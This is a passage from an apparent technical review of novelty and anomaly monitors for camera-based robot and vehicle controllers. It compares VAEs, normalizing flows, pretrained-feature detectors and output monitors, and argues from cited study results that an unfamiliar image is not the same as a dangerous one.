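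The score comes from a normalizing flow, similar to Glow, that takes features computed by YOLOv4 as input rather than raw pixels. The program calculates how strongly the flow's estimated probability would change if each pixel changed slightly, and takes the absolute value of this gradient. The reasoning is that familiar inputs lie near a peak of the probability distribution, where the slope is close to zero, so a steep slope indicates an unfamiliar region. The program averages these absolute values over the regions where YOLOv4 detects a possible object, then searches for the camera settings that minimize this average.

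The published formula uses the slope of the probability density itself, which approaches zero far from the training data, so a very strange region would look familiar. For a standard normal distribution, the size of this slope is 0 at the centre and 0.24 at a distance of 1, but only 0.0005 at a distance of 4. The slope of the log density grows with distance, with sizes of 0, 1 and 4 at the same points. Code for normalizing flows usually computes the log density, so the experiment may have avoided the problem.

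| Camera settings | Correct detections in 83 trials |
|---|---|
| Default | 45 |
| Automatic exposure and white balance | 42 |
| Chosen with the flow's probability for the whole image | 71 |
| Chosen with the flow gradient | 114 |

The gradient method found 60% more objects than the next best method, but it found only 17% of them if each object counted at most once per trial. No method found the apple or the computer mouse, which stood close to the lamp. The gain over the whole-image score supports judging regions separately, since no single setting made every object visible.

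The baselines did not include a VAE, so the experiment cannot show whether one would have chosen worse settings. The method is also slow. The search used 50 candidate settings and 200 iterations, which could require up to 10,000 images, or more than five minutes at 30 images a second. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out some robot applications.

### Darkness, blur and hidden faults on a small car

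The VAE had a better result in a direct comparison on a physical car. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving racing car, on an indoor track of about 20 metres. One network steered the car, and another, the safety predictor, estimated from a single image whether the car would still be close enough to its intended path up to 50 frames later.

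The researchers drove the car under four conditions absent from training. Two of them, darkness and blur, changed the images directly. The third added noise to the steering and throttle commands, and the fourth delayed the processing and sometimes froze the video, but both left individual frames looking normal. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating these drives from normal ones.

| Score | Dark | Blur | Command noise | Delay |
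|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety predictor's own confidence | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.461 | 0.453 | 0.490 | 0.535 |
| Size of the network's internal features | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.562 | 0.732 |
| VAE reconstruction error | 0.899 | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.809 |
| Separate score for motion and control | 0.608 | 0.516 | 0.669 | 0.558 |
| VAE error plus motion score | 0.897 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.810 |

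MC-Dropout did well in the Udacity tests and no better than chance in this table, but the two studies measured different things. Grewal and colleagues counted how many failures a score predicted, while this table shows how well a score detects a changed condition, whether or not the car is in danger.

The VAE's success in detecting command noise and delay is surprising, since neither fault alters the camera image directly. Mao and colleagues explain that the faults push the car off course until the camera's view becomes unfamiliar. This can only be part of the explanation, because the car was often off course in normal driving too. About 47% of the normal frames were labelled unsafe because the car was too far from its path, compared with 52% of the frames with command noise. The faults may have pushed the car into more extreme positions, or the recordings may have differed in some other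 way, such as the room's lighting.

Even if the explanation is right, the warning comes only after the car has begun to drift. The score also averages the error over the last 100 frames, or 5 seconds at 20 frames a second. The study does not report how long before a failure the score rose.

The team used the VAE's error to correct the safety predictor's confidence and not to stop the car. The predictor's output is a probability, and the program divides its log-odds by a "temperature" that grows with the VAE error:

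temperature = base value × exp(w₁ × VAE error + w₂ × motion score)

A temperature of 2 lowers 95% confidence to 81%. The team fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ on artificially altered data that included fog and frost but no changes in brightness, contrast or blur.

The calibration error, the average gap between the predictor's confidence and how often it was right, was 0.274 without correction, 0.184 with the best existing method and 0.116 with the new one. Using the VAE error without the motion score also gave 0.116 and avoids the slowest part of the calculation. In the dark, the calibration error was still 0.165. Lowering the predictor's confidence doesn't restore its lost accuracy. Its AUROC for telling safe from unsafe moments fell from 0.944 in normal conditions to 0.676 in the dark.

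### Where pretrained features have replaced small VAEs

Many recent detectors use features from a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. These features describe shapes and objects as well as pixel values. Generative models trained on pixels often rate simple unfamiliar images as familiar, and pretrained features can help with this problem. The flow in the robot-arm study uses them for this reason.

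*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compares eight feature-based detectors on AnoVox, a set of simulated driving scenes from CARLA. The anomalies were objects in dangerous places on the road, so the benchmark does not cover rain or darkness. The comparison also includes no VAE. The researchers chose feature-based methods mainly for their efficiency, and they note that autoencoders often rebuild anomalies too well to detect them.

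The table shows six of their results. The F1-scores are somewhat flattering, because the researchers set each alarm threshold on the test images.

| Detector | Pretrained network | AUROC | F1 | Memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | MobileNet | 0.98 | 0.89 | 13 MB | 18 ms |
| PatchCore | MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.95 | 38 MB | 50 ms |
| Tiny-Dinomaly | DeiT-Tiny | 0.99 | 0.93 | 38 MB | 19 ms |
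| FastFlow | DeiT-Small | 1.00 | 0.97 | 117 MB | 28 ms |
| PaDiM | WideResNet | 0.98 | 0.91 | 3,900 MB | 24,000 ms |
| SuperSimpleNet | DeiT-Small | 0.58 | 0.38 | 97 MB | 32 ms |

SuperSimpleNet's result shows that pretrained features alone do not guarantee success. The near-perfect scores come from only 1,850 frames in ten scenes, and frames from the same scene resemble each other. Most of the detectors can also locate the anomaly in the image, which a KL score cannot do. PatchCore did this poorly despite its high AUROC. Tiny-Dinomaly was among the best at it, although its larger version missed small, distant objects and made errors on curves.

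Low computing requirements used to be the clearest argument for a VAE, but that argument is now weaker. The 8-bit beta-VAE for the Duckiebot takes about 18 MB, more than FastFlow with MobileNet. The running times are not comparable because Genilotti and colleagues measured theirs on an Intel i5 computer, which is much faster than a Duckiebot's.

A VAE still has the advantage on very small computers or simple accelerator chips, and on robots that already run a VAE for another purpose. The distilled encoder by Rahiminasab and colleagues needs only 4.4 MB. On the DonkeyCar, for example, the VAE was already part of a model that predicts how the scene will change, and computing the reconstruction error took about half a millisecond per frame.

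A monitor that sets limits on simple image statistics can also detect lighting changes, and it needs even less computation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor checks the same four image properties, including brightness, as the drone monitor by Torens and colleagues. When the researchers brightened the images moderately, the runway network failed on 45.1% of them. The monitor caught nearly all of these failures, but it also rejected almost every image the network got right. Neither the Udacity nor the DonkeyCar study compared its VAE with limits of this kind, though a limit on brightness alone might well have detected the dark drives.

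### Novelty is not the same as danger

All the novelty monitors above share a limit that better detection cannot remove. An unfamiliar image does not always lead to a mistake, and a familiar one does not always lead to the right action. With a perfect novelty detector, four outcomes are possible:

| | Controller right | Controller wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar image** | Needless stop | Useful alarm |
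| **Familiar image** | No alarm, correctly | Missed failure |

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) show how large these groups can be. They studied networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, one network completed 79% of its household tasks in ordinary conditions and 60% when the lighting changed.

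Suppose the robot makes 1,000 attempts, 100 of them in changed light. It fails 40 times in changed light and 189 times in ordinary light. A perfect novelty detector would stop all 100 attempts in changed light, including 60 that would have succeeded. It would prevent 40 of the 229 failures, or 17%.

The actual detectors behaved much like this. Two of them, logpZO and RND-OE, check for unfamiliar inputs using the control network's internal features. They were compared with monitors that check the robot's planned actions. All thresholds came from successful runs in ordinary conditions. The table gives the results under changed lighting.

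| Monitor | What it measures | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Unfamiliar input | 100% | 27% |
| RND-OE | Unfamiliar input | 100% | 29% |
| STAC | Consistency between successive plans | 59% | 79% |
| ACE | Spread of the planned actions | 84% | 68% |
| Velocity-field disagreement | Disagreement between two networks | 94% | 66% |

Römer and colleagues propose the last of these. The control network produces an action by starting from random numbers and shifting them step by step towards a sensible movement. The monitor runs a separately trained copy of the network and measures how much the two networks' shifts differ. A lighting change that does not affect the robot's plan should make little difference to this measurement. The second network added 89 milliseconds to each planning step on a powerful graphics card, and a version that needs less computation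 added 32.

The runway study found the same weakness in ordinary images. The runway network was wrong on 20.2% of them. The monitor based on image statistics rejected 19% of the images, but the network was still wrong on 19.9% of the rest, so rejecting images at random would have worked almost as well. A monitor that checked the network's internal features rejected 11% and lowered the error rate on the rest to 18.1%, a small but real improvement.

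A network can fail on familiar images for several reasons. The traffic-sign recogniser that Hodge and colleagues describe may fail to learn a sign because of its training settings, and a novelty detector trained on the same images would accept that sign as familiar. The deliberately damaged steering networks in Udacity can also fail on familiar images.

Monitoring the controller's outputs as well as its images can help show whether unfamiliar images affect what the controller does. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. They trained one classifier on the images and another on the outputs to tell new data from old, then used a martingale to check whether each classifier kept succeeding. A noisy camera should change only the images, while a new airport should change the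 outputs too.

An output monitor recognised camera noise after 15 samples on average and a new airport after 22. A conformal martingale, the kind of test that the beta-VAE detector uses, needed 38 and 63. Under the output monitor's formula, even a classifier that never made a mistake would need 13 samples to reach the alarm threshold. But an output monitor checks only whether the outputs look normal as a group, so it would miss a steering network that turned left and right as often as usual but at the wrong moments.

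### Why novelty can still be useful

An alternative to novelty detection is to monitor the controller's uncertainty, but this works only if the controller becomes less certain when it is wrong. On the DonkeyCar, the safety predictor's confidence was barely better than chance at recognising darkness, while the VAE scored 0.899.

The runway network was wrong 81.6% of the time when the images contained heavy noise. The monitor based on the network's internal features caught only 6% of these failures, probably because the noise had disturbed the features too. The monitor based on image statistics rejected every one of these images. Dario and colleagues therefore run the image check first and the feature check on the images that pass.

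Disagreement between networks can also miss failures that novelty detectors catch. Römer and colleagues tested a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. Velocity-field disagreement flagged 60% of the failed runs, while the novelty detectors logpZO and RND-OE flagged about 90% and 98%. The novelty detectors also raised many more false alarms. Only 49% of successful runs with logpZO and 40% with RND-OE had no alarm, compared with 87% with velocity-field disagreement.

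Whether the robot should stop whenever the lighting changes depends on how much worse a failure is than a needless stop. In changed lighting, the simulated arm failed in 40% of its attempts. If a stop always prevents the failure, stopping every such attempt is worthwhile when a failure is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless stop. If a failure is more than about 3.8 times as bad, then by the same calculation the robot should stop in ordinary light too, so it should not be working at all.
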